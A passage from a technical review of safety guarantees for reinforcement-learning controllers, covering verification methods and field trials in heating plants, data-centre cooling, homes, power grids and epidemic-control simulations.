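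Part of the problem is how the program estimates the loss $L$. It cannot observe the simulator's probabilities, so it records the probability that the latent model assigned to each outcome that occurred, averages these probabilities and subtracts the result from 1. For a fair coin and a perfect model of it, this gives 0.5, although the true loss is zero. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the method overestimates $L$ on average, so the guarantee remains valid. But even if only one step in a hundred is a coin flip and the rest are predictable, a perfect model has an estimated loss of 0.005 and a starting-state bound of 50. Improving the model therefore cannot make this bound useful for most random systems.

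In a 2026 research agenda, Delgrange calls current estimators of this error conservative and often static. They assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that training has explored every state, but a policy reaches new states as it improves. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot discovers a rarely used shortcut, and its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because no forklift appeared there in the data. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates during learning and marking such routes as uncertified, but does not test this in the agenda.

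The method also assumes that the system runs in episodes, which limits where it applies. A heating plant that runs continuously never resets. If a queue can grow without limit, assuming that it keeps returning to its reset state assumes much of what a stability proof would have to show.

Discounting also weakens the result because late failures barely affect the value, as in discounted LTL. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 gives these failures more weight but makes both bounds larger.

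### Predicted and observed values

The 2025 study tested WAE-DQN on two tasks that involved navigating through rooms. One was a grid world with rooms of 20 by 20 cells, and the other was a map for the video game Doom, where the agent sees images. In both, opponents moved between rooms. The researchers trained four policies for each task, one for each direction in which the agent could leave a room. A planner treated each policy's predicted value as the probability of getting through a room and chose the best route on a map of the rooms. An ordinary deep Q-network struggled to learn the nine-room grid as a single task.

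The predicted and observed values below are discounted with $\gamma = 0.99$, but the success rate is not. The researchers estimated the observed results from 30 runs.

| Task | Predicted value | Observed value | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 0.138 | 0.075 | 55% |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 0.434 | 0.010 | 70% |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 3 lives | 0.176 | 0.008 | 49% |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 0.346 | 0.008 | 57% |
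| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 0.004 | 0.000006 | 3% |
| Doom, 8 opponents | 0.242 | 0.234 | 89% |
| Doom, 14 opponents | 0.165 | 0.167 | 78% |
| Doom, 20 opponents | 0.087 | 0.069 | 39% |

Two of the three Doom predictions were within 4 percent of the observed value, and the third was 26 percent too high. This is better evidence for the latent models than the theorem provides, although it comes from testing rather than proof.

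The grid predictions were all too high, by factors of about 2 to 760. Delgrange and colleagues call them consistent with the observations because each lies between the observed value and the success rate, but this test is lenient. In the second row, the predicted value of 0.434 would fit an agent that always reaches the goal in about 83 steps, while the observed results fit one that succeeds 70 percent of the time and takes about 420 steps. The grid models also had higher loss limits than the Doom models, so the limits may still indicate which model to trust more.

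The larger grids reused the policies and latent models from the nine-room version without retraining. Another theorem extends the guarantee to policies and models combined in this way, if training covered the states in which the agent enters each room. However, the bound contains a constant that can be enormous, because in the proof it depends on a ratio raised to the power of the number of states in the room. The ratio compares how often the agent enters in a given state during training and during use. With a ratio of only 1.1 and 1,000 states, the result is about $10^{41}$.

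### Keeping the network and simplifying its surroundings

If the environment's equations are known, an engineer can build the finite model from them instead of learning it. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) constructs an MDP in which each abstract state is a set of real states. An abstract state does not specify which of its real states the system occupies, so the model checker uses the worst one at every step to calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure within $k$ steps.

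A policy that chooses actions at random is harder to verify, because its action probabilities can vary within a set of states. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore uses an interval MDP, which gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose a random policy for the tank turns the heater either fully on or off, and chooses "off" with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2 in the cells around 50, 48 and 46 °C. If each step draws at most 2 degrees, a tank at 50 °C can fall below 45 °C within three steps only if the policy chooses "off" three times in a row. The probability of failure is therefore at most $0.2^3$, or 0.8 percent, but could be as low as 0.1 percent. Smaller cells would narrow this range.

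This method verifies that the probability of failure within $k$ steps stays below a chosen limit for every starting state in a region. Unlike a latent model, it provides a guarantee for the original network, and its errors can only overestimate the risk. But it needs a model of the environment and a limited horizon, and the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

### Extracting a decision tree

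A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. The hot-water tank needs only one test, which is whether the temperature is below 66.5 °C. If it is, the tree runs the heater at full power, and otherwise it turns the heater off. The next temperature is between 46 and 69.5 °C with the heater on, and between 64.5 and 85 °C with it off. The tree therefore keeps the tank in range forever, as the two-unit network does.

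Decision trees are easier to check than neural networks because each leaf covers a region simply described by the series of tests leading to it. Checking a one-step property of a tree with 1,000 leaves means checking 1,000 regions, while a network can have exponentially many activation patterns. A person can also read a small tree and notice an implausible threshold. Reading is less helpful for finding consequences that appear several steps later, and a tree with 100,000 leaves is hardly more readable than a network.

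A simpler model can perform worse. With a constant draw of 1 degree per step, the tank's network holds the water at 67 °C with the heater at a steady third of full power. The tree makes the temperature cycle through 66, 68 and 67 °C and starts the heater every nine minutes, which is a disadvantage if switching wears out the equipment. A tree needs ten leaves to match the network's heater power to within five percentage points. Combinations of variables are even harder for a tree to represent. A network can compare two tanks' temperatures with one weighted sum, but an ordinary tree tests one variable at a time and needs about 40 leaves to identify the colder tank whenever the two differ by more than a degree.

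A tree is also difficult to train directly, so researchers usually train a network first and then train a tree to imitate it. Simple imitation tends to fail because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network never visited. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published VIPER, a method that addresses this. It runs the tree, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, adds these examples to the training data, and trains a new tree. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the expected reward, as estimated by the network's Q-values.

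Researchers extracted two decision trees from neural networks and proved that one never loses a simplified version of the game Pong and the other keeps a pole balanced. Both performed as well as the original networks. When the solver first checked the Pong tree, it found a case in which the tree lost. The researchers located the bad decision by examining the tree and corrected it by adding one test at the top. A comparable repair to a network would usually require retraining. These tasks had only a few meaningful inputs, such as the ball's position and speed, so the results don't show that trees can match networks that work from images.

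The proof covers only the tree, not the network that the tree imitates. Suppose the two agree on 99.9 percent of decisions. With 480 decisions a day, they still differ about once every two days, and the network may then do something unsafe. The simplest solution is to deploy the tree. To keep the network, an engineer would have to prove that its actions are also safe throughout each leaf's region, which brings back the problem of verifying a network's individual decisions.

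### Readable policies over unlimited time

Christian Schilling, Anna Lukina and colleagues proved in 2023 that safety is undecidable for systems controlled by decision trees, even when the systems are very simple. A tree can run the same two-counter machines that make the problem undecidable for ReLU networks. Its tests check which line of the program is active and whether a counter is zero, and each leaf gives fixed amounts to add to the counters and the line number. The plant only has to add these amounts to its state. The three-line program that illustrated the proof for networks earlier needs a tree with just four leaves.

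A person can understand every decision in such a tree without being able to predict whether the control loop will ever reach an unsafe state. The problem is decidable over a limited number of steps, but Schilling and colleagues showed that it is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder. Proving that a readable policy is safe forever still requires an argument specific to the system, such as the invariant range that works for the tank.

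## What does the absence of guarantees hold back in energy management?

A learned policy can make many small savings in energy systems. It can run a heating plant's equipment when energy is cheap and store the heat, trade fan power against chiller power in a cooling plant, or charge a battery at night and discharge it at the evening peak. In a power grid, it can relieve an overloaded line by opening or closing switches elsewhere. In heating and cooling plants, the policy usually works at a supervisory level, sending on-off commands and target values while conventional controllers operate the pumps and valves.

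Some operating limits concern only the action itself, and a simple check can enforce them. A 100 kWh battery that already holds 95 kWh can take only 5 kWh more, so a program can cap any larger charging command at that amount. Limits on later consequences are harder to enforce because they depend on what happens after the action. Whether the battery will hold enough charge for a peak six hours away depends on demand that nobody knows yet, and the policy may have to act hours before the battery is at risk of running short.

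These systems also run indefinitely, whereas policies are trained and tested on finite episodes. Suppose the toy hot-water tank is at 67 °C and loses 1 degree per three-minute step when the heater is off, and the policy is scored over one week. Heat left in the tank at the end has no value, so the cheapest policy switches the heater off 66 minutes before the end and finishes at exactly 45 °C, the lower limit. If the plant then keeps running and a production burst removes 4 degrees per step, the tank immediately falls below that limit. A short episode can also hide a slow drift, as in the toy tank whose heater could not quite keep up with the largest draw.

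### The ETA Research Factory

The toy tank is a simplified version of a real one in the ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Two combined heat and power units there burn gas to produce heat and electricity, and a condensing boiler produces heat alone. The buffer tank sits between this equipment and the factory's heating circuits. A second, controllable store can take in heat and release it later. The plant should supply water at 70 °C during production and at 55 °C when only the building needs heat, and the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank must stay within its limits. The combined heat and power units should run for at least three hours at a time on average, because frequent starts wear them out. The water returning to them must not exceed 65 °C.

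Lademann and colleagues report on a learned policy that ran this plant. Engineers trained it in a simulator with the policy-gradient algorithm PPO, in episodes of seven days. Every three minutes, the policy reads the storage temperatures, heat demand, equipment state and energy prices, then picks one of three settings for each of four components, which gives 81 combinations. An action mask, which is a small shield, sets the probability of forbidden choices to zero. Here it guarantees that the policy does not switch off a combined unit during the unit's first three hours.

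The temperature limits have weaker protection. If the buffer tank leaves its permitted temperature range, the plant's ordinary rule-based controller replaces the policy until the temperature is back in range. Because this fallback starts only after a violation, it does not prevent one. In the toy tank, a production burst would keep lowering the temperature even after the fallback had turned the heater to full power.

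The engineers compared the policy with the rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and then over three days on the real plant. The supply shortfall in the table is how far the water at the top of the buffer tank is below its target temperature.

| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, policy | Plant, rules | Plant, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
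| Supply shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Mean runtime of combined units (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The policy cut costs by 18 percent in simulation, but on the plant it cost about 4 percent more than the rules, and its supply shortfall was three times as large. Three days are too few to tell whether the cost difference of 0.3 cents is real, especially since the two runs began with the plant in different states. The shortfall is harder to dismiss, although it also comes from a single run. Lademann and colleagues describe the policy's operation as stable in both settings, but three days are little evidence of long-run stability. Even three days without any violation would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a policy that fails on 63 percent of days.

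### Which failures a guarantee would have prevented

Both in simulation and on the plant, the policy kept the controllable store permanently active, switching often between charging and discharging, and never used the second combined unit. The plant then responded as if it had a larger tank, which steadied the temperature but did not exploit changes in electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute this behaviour mainly to the lack of forecasts, the weighting of delayed rewards and a discount factor that gave the future too little weight.

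Those faults limited the policy's savings, but they do not explain why it did worse on the plant than in the simulator, where it also had no forecasts and still cut costs by 18 percent. The difference must come mostly from the simulator's errors, chance, or both. The engineers had calibrated the simulator with measurements from the plant, and its energy totals over two days were off by 6 percent for electricity and 5 percent for gas, but it could still have been wrong about the temperature at particular moments. Several calibrated values also ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests that the model left something out or that some measurements were wrong.

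The rule-based controller had a shortfall of 1.1 K in both settings, so on this measure the simulator was accurate enough for that controller but not for the learned policy. This is a common risk of training in a simulator, because training favours any behaviour that scores well there, including behaviour that benefits from the simulator's errors.

A proof about the simulated plant would not have prevented the shortfall, because it could have been valid while the real water was still 3.5 K too cold. A guarantee covering every plant whose behaviour lies within a stated distance of the model would be more useful. If the engineers had tried and failed to prove it, they would have had a warning before the test. But such a guarantee would be hard to prove, because the ETA model combines slow heat flows with abrupt switching and has at least six storage temperatures, while certificates for nonlinear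 systems have mostly worked with two to six variables.

Because the policy had no guarantee of stability, the engineers reduced each component's continuous settings to a few fixed ones to keep the real plant stable. Lademann and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the policy can save. A policy with a proof of stability might have been allowed finer control. The experiment does not measure how much the coarse settings reduced the savings, and forecasts might have helped more than finer control.

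Operators may also distrust a policy that works well. Lademann and colleagues point out that a policy's pattern of operation can differ greatly from the rules operators know, as it did here, and that explaining individual actions may not be enough to win acceptance. A proof that the tank stays in range would not tell an operator why the second combined unit never runs.

### From advice to control in Google's data centres

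Learned controllers have done better in cooling, where some have run equipment in daily use. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind developed a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and managers decided whether to follow them. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the system cut the energy used for cooling by around 40 percent.

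*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains why Google let its AI system control cooling directly instead of only recommending actions. Operators had learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. They asked whether they could get similar energy savings without the manual work. By August 2018, the system was directly controlling cooling in several data centres.

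Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect future energy use, and the program chose the action with the lowest predicted use among those that met its safety limits. It discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with confidence. It also checked its choice against the operators' limits, and each data centre's local control system then checked it separately. If the system violated a limit anyway, it switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time. These safeguards make an accident less likely, but they do not guarantee that temperatures will stay within limits, because the networks' predictions can be wrong.

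The average saving rose from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later. Google had confined the program to a narrow operating range for safety, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this reduced the savings, but they do not estimate by how much. The gap between 40 and 30 percent is not a reliable measure of the reduction, because the two figures may have different baselines.

It is disputed whether the controller in Google's data centres used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it, on the grounds that no public primary source establishes that it learned by reinforcement rather than by prediction alone. However, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes its algorithm as similar to the one in those data centres.

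### Two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane, tested their learned controller for three months each at a university's cooling plant and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They alternated it daily with Trane's rule-based controller so that both ran in similar weather. The learned controller used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

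The program had to keep within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates. Every five minutes, it sampled about 100,000 actions that met all 59 action limits. A group of neural networks then predicted the energy use and the 24 measurements for each action. The program rejected an action if a predicted measurement, plus a margin based on how much the networks' predictions differed, broke a limit. Its actions therefore always met the action limits, but keeping the measurements within their limits depended on good enough predictions. Luo and colleagues write that they found it impossible to guarantee limits on future observations. The building's own control system also made safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment.

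The learned controller met the measurement limits about as often as Trane's rules did. Neither always met them, sometimes because the engineers had set a limit too tight. The building managers had therefore already been using a conventional controller that was not guaranteed to meet the limits either.

Writing the specification was difficult because facility managers can recognise when something is wrong much more easily than they can list every limit in advance. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, so the engineers had to work out with the managers which limits were necessary. Engineers would need such a list before they could begin a formal proof.

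A proof would also hold only while the plant behaves as the model assumes. In these buildings, temperature sensors drifted, and recalibrating them suddenly changed the readings. Cleaning a chiller's heat exchanger raises its efficiency at once. Lademann and colleagues describe similar changes in industrial plants, where owners also add components and suppliers change their tariffs. Each change can require recalibrating the simulator and training the policy further, and could also invalidate an existing proof.

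### Newer trials in a data centre and a house

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy without a simulator, using 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. The rooms host a large video-sharing website. The policy set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units. At first, the data centre's operator let it control only 4 of the 11 units in one room, while conventional controllers ran the others. After these tests went well, the operator let it control 6 units, then all 11.

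The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours (about 83 days) in total during 2024. It reduced the cooling units' energy use per unit of server energy by 14 to 21 percent, and the researchers observed no violation of the 25 °C limit for the air supplied to the servers. If the days were independent, this record would still be compatible with violations on up to 3.5 percent of days. The longest comparison with the conventional controller involved only four units and lasted two weeks for each controller.

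Tests on a smaller installation with 22 servers show why the operator was cautious. Two other reinforcement-learning methods used little energy but let the supply air get too warm, which could have put a customer's servers at risk in a working data center. Zhan and colleagues' policy stayed within the temperature limit throughout its six-hour runs.

Operators also have a strong financial reason to be cautious. In the first server room, the air-cooling units' average power fell from about 24 to 20 kW, while the servers used about 550 kW. At 10 cents per kWh, that 4 kW reduction saves about $3,500 a year. One overheating incident that damaged a few servers could cost more than the policy would save in several years, so a guarantee would be worth more to this operator than a few extra percentage points of savings.

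A house can tolerate more mistakes. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods for a month each in the same occupied house in Indiana. Model predictive control (MPC) makes a new short-term plan at every step. Both controllers adjusted the thermostat of a heat pump, whose own controls ran the compressor and fan.

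Reinforcement learning reduced energy use by 20.9 percent and model predictive control (MPC) by 18.1 percent, but the uncertainty was large, with a 95 percent confidence interval for reinforcement learning of 2.6 to 38.3 percent. Reinforcement learning also kept the house cooler. After the researchers adjusted for indoor temperature, the savings were 8.0 percent for reinforcement learning and 11.3 percent for MPC. The difference between the two was not statistically significant before or after the adjustment.

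The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learned controller. The first report came on the second day, when the controller was still adapting and the house got too cold. A guaranteed lower limit on temperature could have prevented this. The other two times, the house was at 18 °C, as the occupants had requested for that time, so a controller proven to meet their specification could have received the same complaints.

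Other problems were unrelated to the policy's decisions. Failures in an outside data service or in the measuring equipment interrupted the trial five times, and about seven days were lost. The controller's model of the house also became unrealistic during the month, implying that sunshine cooled the rooms. The controller still saved energy, so a policy can be useful even when its model would be a poor basis for a proof.

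### How rarely learned control leaves the simulator

Such trials are unusual. Mulayim and colleagues found only four earlier peer-reviewed studies that tested reinforcement learning in homes, for a total of 43 days. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) counted 2,892 papers on using these two methods for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.

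| Method | Papers without field tests | Papers with field tests | Share with field tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 2,148 | 90 | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 638 | 16 | 2.4% |

These counts give only modest support to Marzari and colleagues' view that missing guarantees are a major barrier to deployment. Engineers can write temperature limits directly into an MPC plan, although how well the plan keeps to them depends on the accuracy of its model. If the lack of explicit limits were the main obstacle, MPC should be far more common in real buildings. Its share of field tests is higher than that of reinforcement learning but still only 4 percent, and research on reinforcement learning for buildings took off about a decade later. Khabbazi and colleagues report that industry has been slow to adopt either method. Industry may now be adopting MPC faster, since *Commercial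 building HVAC demand flexibility with model predictive control* (2025) notes that a few control companies have begun to include it in their products.

Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71 percent of the field tests used methods that could give unreliable estimates of performance. Some, for example, controlled only part of a building. If a controller lets one room cool while its neighbours stay warm, heat leaks in through the walls, and the measured savings include energy that other rooms supplied. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) examines such tests. In the more reliable studies, which covered both methods, costs fell by an average of 16 percent in homes and 13 percent in commercial buildings. Only 13 of the 104 field papers reported the costs of installing and maintaining the controller or discussed related difficulties, so it is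 often unclear whether the savings would pay for the controller.

Research on data centres has a similar gap. In *Reinforcement learning for data center energy efficiency optimization*, Kahil, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies and found a lack of real-time validation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. It adds that changing conditions have made controllers perform worse in the field, and that simplified assumptions about load or occupancy inflate simulation results.

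### Power grids and the loss of any one component

In a power grid, a local mistake can spread. Suppose three identical lines carry 240 MW to a city, 80 MW each, and each line can carry 100 MW. If one fails, the other two have to carry 120 MW each, so protective devices disconnect them and the city loses its supply. The blackout of August 2003 was a cascade of this general kind. It began when power lines touched trees in Ohio, and it cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

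Grid operators therefore follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. Under this rule, the three lines can carry no more than 200 MW in total. A policy cannot meet the rule by performing well on average, because the rule covers every possible single failure, however unlikely.

Reinforcement learning is attractive here because a grid can be connected in so many ways. At a substation with two busbars (the conductors to which lines, generators and consumers connect), an operator can redirect power by moving connections from one bar to the other. This costs almost nothing, whereas paying power stations to change their output is expensive. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) count 55 possible switching actions at a substation with seven connections, and more than 65,000 arrangements at some larger ones.

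Their largest test grid has 186 lines. If a power-flow calculation takes a millisecond, checking 65,000 arrangements against the loss of each line takes about 3.4 hours, far too long for a decision every five minutes. If a policy proposes the ten most promising arrangements, checking them takes about two seconds. The check then acts as a shield, so the policy needs no guarantee for this purpose.

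But this check covers only one moment. After a line fails, operators need to return the grid to a state that could survive another failure, and they may not be able to reverse a recent switch immediately. An arrangement that passes the check at noon could therefore leave them no good options for the evening peak. A steady power-flow calculation also omits rapid swings in voltage and frequency.

### What the grid benchmarks measure

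Much of the research comes from the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) series of competitions. They use Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE, in which a program must keep a grid running despite changing demand and line failures. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the test grids range from 5 to 118 substations, and some include an opponent that attacks the grid. Marchesini and colleagues find the entries hard to compare because each used its own inputs and a very limited set of actions.

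RL2Grid provides a common test, built with transmission operators in France, Britain and Germany. It has 39 tasks, each covering a month in five-minute steps. Lines go out of service for maintenance, and in some tasks an opponent disconnects random lines without warning. The simulator limits how much power a line can carry and how quickly a generator can change its output, and it imposes waiting times before a disconnected line can return to service. Two simple practices taken from human operators, reconnecting lines and leaving the grid alone, greatly improved every learning algorithm tested.

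Random disconnections test whether a policy can recover from some failures, but not whether it could survive every one. The main measure is how long the grid keeps running, and a high score can still mean an unacceptable risk. A policy that gets through 99 percent of months without a collapse would still have one about every eight years. To show with 95 percent confidence that collapses happen less than once a century, a policy would have to complete about 3,600 simulated months without one. A fast simulator can run that many months, but the result would apply only to the failures it includes.

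The usual way of adding safety limits to training also fits grids poorly. Marchesini and colleagues explain that grid limits normally apply at every instant, while common algorithms can more easily limit the total number or size of violations over an episode. Suppose a policy is allowed to overload a line in 0.1 percent of its five-minute steps. Over a 30-day month, that allows eight overloaded steps, or 40 minutes. If those steps are consecutive, the line might disconnect and start a cascade.

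Heating plants give a controller more time to correct a mistake than power grids do. Lademann and colleagues draw this contrast, citing a 2025 workshop paper by Matthew Schlegel, Martha White and others that takes a general list of obstacles to real-world reinforcement learning and applies it to power grids. A tank that is 3.5 K too cold can warm up again under the fallback rules, but a collapsed grid has no such fallback, and restoring supply can take hours or days.

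Marchesini and colleagues report that human operators still reconfigure the grid by hand, guided by what has worked before. A learned policy could serve as an adviser, as Google's system did before 2018, and both the operator and a power-flow check could reject its proposals. Direct control would be a much larger step, and operators of critical infrastructure also have legal duties to consider. They already accept protective devices that disconnect overloaded lines without human involvement, but those devices follow rules simple enough for engineers to analyse in advance.

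## What does the absence of guarantees hold back in epidemic control?

Epidemic control leaves even less room for error than running a power grid, because nobody can reverse the infections and deaths that follow a bad decision. Every week or so, health authorities can close or reopen schools, restrict travel, or change whom they test and vaccinate. Researchers have trained reinforcement-learning policies for all of these decisions, but almost always in simulation.

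### An epidemic as a decision problem

Most of the simulators build on compartment models, which divide a population into groups by state of health. The simplest, SIR, counts the people who are susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$). Suppose each step is one generation of infections, the time in which infected people pass the disease on and recover. The number of infected people then changes as

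$$I' = R_0\,(1-u)\,\frac{S}{N}\,I,$$

where $N$ is the population and $u$ is the share of contacts that the authority's measures prevent. The basic reproduction number $R_0$ is the average number of people whom one infected person infects if everyone else is susceptible and there are no measures. In a town of 100,000 people with $R_0 = 2.4$, 100 infections lead to about 240 in the next generation, or to 120 if closures halve all contacts. The whole factor in front of $I$ is the effective reproduction number. The epidemic grows while this number is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1.

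Researchers turn the model into a Markov decision process by using the counts as the state and the measures as the actions. The reward usually penalizes infections or deaths and the economic cost of the measures. Many models add an exposed group, people who have caught the disease but cannot pass it on yet, which turns SIR into SEIR. Agent-based simulators instead follow every simulated person through home, work and shops.

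None of these counts can grow without limit as a queue can, because none can exceed the population. If recovered people stay immune, the epidemic must also end, since each person can catch the disease only once. The main obstacle is therefore the size of the state space. The town's three SIR counts have about 5 billion possible combinations, which a computer can search. An SEIR model with four age groups of 25,000 people each has about $5 \times 10^{49}$ combinations, and a simulator that assigns one of nine health states to each of 1,000 people has about $10^{954}$.

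The authority also doesn't know which of these states the epidemic is in, because some infected people have no symptoms and test results arrive late. A policy can partly make up for this by using recent history, but that also makes the policy harder to verify. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (Bolshov and Chumachenko, 2026) reviews one study in which 20 days of data worked better than 5 or 40, and another in which a 30-day memory worked best.

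The number of possible actions grows quickly too. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a study with nine types of measures, from school closures to travel controls, each with four levels of strictness. That gives 262,144 combinations for every weekly decision.

### School closures in 379 districts

*Deep reinforcement learning for large-scale epidemic control* (Libin, Moonens and colleagues, 2020) models pandemic influenza in all 379 districts of Great Britain. Each district has its own SEIR model with four age groups, and commuters carry the infection between districts. Every week, the policy opens or closes a district's schools, with a limit of two, four or six weeks of closure in total. For each district, it receives 16 counts of people and the number of closure weeks left. The reward counts only infections, so only the limit accounts for the downsides of closing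 schools.

For a single district, Libin and colleagues could compare the learned policy with the best possible one. Without the model's random variation, a policy is a list of the weeks in which schools close, and a computer can try all 177,100 ways to choose six weeks out of 25. The researchers trained policies with PPO for ten districts and two values of $R_0$, then simulated each policy 1,000 times. The results matched those of the best list in every setting. This is a much stronger check than most trained policies get, but it covers typical results in the model, not the worst case.

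They then trained one policy for 11 closely connected districts in Cornwall and Devon. Exhaustive search is impossible there because six closures per district can be combined in about $5 \times 10^{57}$ ways. The joint policy prevented more infections than 11 separately trained policies, especially at the lower $R_0$ of 1.8. The researchers suspect that a faster epidemic leaves less time to benefit from coordination.

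Libin and colleagues acknowledge that the learned policies are hard to interpret, especially the joint one. The infection reaches each district at a random time, so the same week can be early in one district's epidemic and late in another's. Officials therefore can't easily check the policy by reading its decisions. Formal verification isn't feasible either, because the joint policy has 187 inputs, far more than certificate methods can usually handle.

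The policy also needs numbers that no authority has, such as how many people in each age group are infected but not yet infectious. When the researchers compared their model with the 2009 influenza pandemic, they had to divide the model's infections by four, because the official figures covered only people with symptoms. An authority would have to estimate most of the policy's inputs, and the experiments did not test how well the policy works with estimates.

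### Trading deaths against economic losses

Most later studies include economic costs in the reward. In *EpidemiOptim*, Colas, Rouillon and colleagues (2020) present software for comparing policies on several criteria at once. They tested it on a model of COVID-19 in the Paris region, which has about 12 million people. The policy determines whether to impose a partial lockdown each week for a year, and it is scored on deaths and lost economic output.

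One of their methods, a deep Q-network, minimises a weighted sum of the two costs, so they trained a separate network for each of 21 weightings. Another, an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II, searches for a set of policies with different trade-offs. When deaths were kept below 1,000, the Q-networks' policies cost about 20 billion euros less than NSGA-II's. Above 25,000 deaths, NSGA-II's policies cost 10 to 15 billion euros less for the same number of deaths.

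These figures are averages, and some are misleading. Colas and colleagues report that policies averaging 1,000 to 50,000 deaths usually led to either few deaths or many in any single run, depending on the epidemic and how it started. A policy averaging 25,000 deaths could therefore almost stop the epidemic in half the runs and allow 50,000 deaths in the other half, so an official who chose it as a compromise could get either outcome.

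One variant lets the user set a maximum number of deaths or a maximum economic cost. A network estimates how many future weeks will exceed the limit, and the policy avoids actions for which the estimate is 1 or more. This is much weaker than a guarantee, because the estimate may be wrong and the policy can still choose an action with an estimate of 0.9, which could mean a 90 percent chance of exceeding the limit for one week.

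With a fixed episode length, a policy can let infections rise in the last few weeks without penalty, the same problem as in the heating plant. Colas and colleagues hid the date and the end of the episode from the Q-networks to prevent this, but NSGA-II cannot avoid the problem because it scores whole runs. The strictest NSGA-II policies also kept imposing lockdowns in a regular cycle when there appeared to be no new cases.

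Weighted sums can also rule out reasonable compromises, as Liu and colleagues warn. Suppose a strict policy costs 100 billion euros and results in no deaths, a lax one costs nothing and results in 100,000 deaths, and a moderate one costs 55 billion euros and results in 55,000 deaths. If a billion euros and a thousand deaths each count as one unit, and the two weights add up to 1, the moderate policy always scores 55, while at least one of the extremes scores 50 or less. Lower scores are better, so no choice of weights selects the moderate policy, even if most people would prefer it. The weights are also often hard to defend. In one study that Liu and colleagues describe, a death counts only two and a half times as much as an infection.

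Someone has to decide how much lost economic output a life is worth before anyone can specify what a policy must be proven to do, so a guarantee would not settle that trade-off. Colas and colleagues let the user choose the weights for it and write that optimisation algorithms should never replace decision-makers in an epidemic.

### Simulated people

Agent-based simulators can represent measures that compartment models represent only roughly, such as masks or limits on gatherings. The largest in Bolshov and Chumachenko's review simulates more than 10 million people. In its simulation of King County in the United States, the learned policy ended an outbreak in 41 days with six days of lockdown, while other policies took 118 to 141 days. Another simulator in the review gives the policy only imperfect test results and hospital figures, like those a real authority would have, and the policy still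 kept critical cases within hospital capacity.

In *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues (2025) examined how to compare such policies. They simulated 1,000 people for 100 days, with weekly decisions on lockdowns and vaccination, and trained policies with eight variants of two algorithms. In the scenario where good masks were plentiful, the two highest average rewards were 2.940 and 2.938. Every test sequence from those two variants ended in the best state, with few people ill, in hospital or in poverty.

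However, these two variants had visited only 5 of 45 possible combinations of illness, hospitalisation and poverty during training, so their good results provide little evidence about how they would act in a worse epidemic. When good masks were scarce, the first- and sixth-ranked variants swapped places.

Gaur and colleagues propose ranking algorithms by five measures together, including how many states they visit in training. The variant that came first when masks were plentiful ranked highly because it had explored more, although it reached the "best" state in only 35 percent of its test sequences. That state allows up to 5 percent of the population to be in hospital, but by the World Health Organization figures that the paper cites, no country has hospital beds for more than 1.43 percent of its people. Hospitals could therefore collapse even under a policy proven to always reach this state.

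### Which policies anyone has used

Bolshov and Chumachenko screened 512 records and found 13 studies that used deep reinforcement learning to choose measures such as closures and distancing, all of which tested their policies only in simulation. The learned policies beat simple rules and real governments' strategies across the studies, but the simulators were the researchers' own. The heating policy at the ETA Research Factory also beat the ordinary rules in its simulator, but it did not beat them in a three-day trial on the real plant, and no closure policy has had even that much real-world testing.

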